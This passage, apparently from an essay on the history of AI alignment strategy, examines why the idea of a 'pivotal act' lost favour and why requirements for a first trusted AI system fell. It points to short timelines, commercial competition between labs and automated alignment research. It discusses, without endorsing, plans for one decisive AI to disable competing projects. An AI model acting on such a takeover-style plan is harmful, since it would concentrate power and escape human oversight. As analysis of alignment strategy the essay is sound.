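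If AGI may arrive within a few years, a plan that needs a full theory of how an AI thinks is unlikely to be ready. This led people who expected to build AGI anyway to favour automated research, and people who thought the research could not be finished in time to favour a halt. Shorter timelines therefore cannot by themselves explain why the requirements for the first trusted system fell.

The growth of a commercial industry undermined the idea of a single project. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group, not a large industry. A pivotal act suits a small group with a long, secret lead, but by Amodei's estimate, which StanislavKrym reposted, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These companies also have reasons to prefer a world with several developers. OpenAI argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice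 and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A company that sells AI to the public can combine those aims with safety research much more easily than with a plan to disable its competitors.

Commercial companies would probably have wanted automated researchers even if nobody had proposed a pivotal act. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the company's first goal. OpenAI would then use it for alignment work as well as for its business, while looking for ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

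Ideas about a single decisive AI may still have had some indirect influence. Dai argues that talk of building a Friendly AI helped to inspire DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the early plans helped create the industry that made them impractical. Critch's and Christiano's objections may also have kept some people at AI companies from adopting plans for a pivotal act, though probably few, since Critch reported that the leading companies did not seem to favour one when he raised his objections.

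The evidence supports only rough estimates. Within MIRI, dropping the pivotal act accounts for nearly all of the fall in how capable an aligned AI needed to be in the near term. At the companies that now lead the field, it accounts for little or none of the fall, because their plans did not grow out of a pivotal act. Its share across the whole field is probably small, but any exact percentage would be a guess, because several causes acted at once and some of them also led MIRI to change course.

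The requirements that rose depend more directly on the absence of a pivotal act. If neither a project nor governments stop the others from building dangerous AI, every project that can build it has to be careful for as long as it can. This is true whatever persuaded people to give up on one decisive AI.
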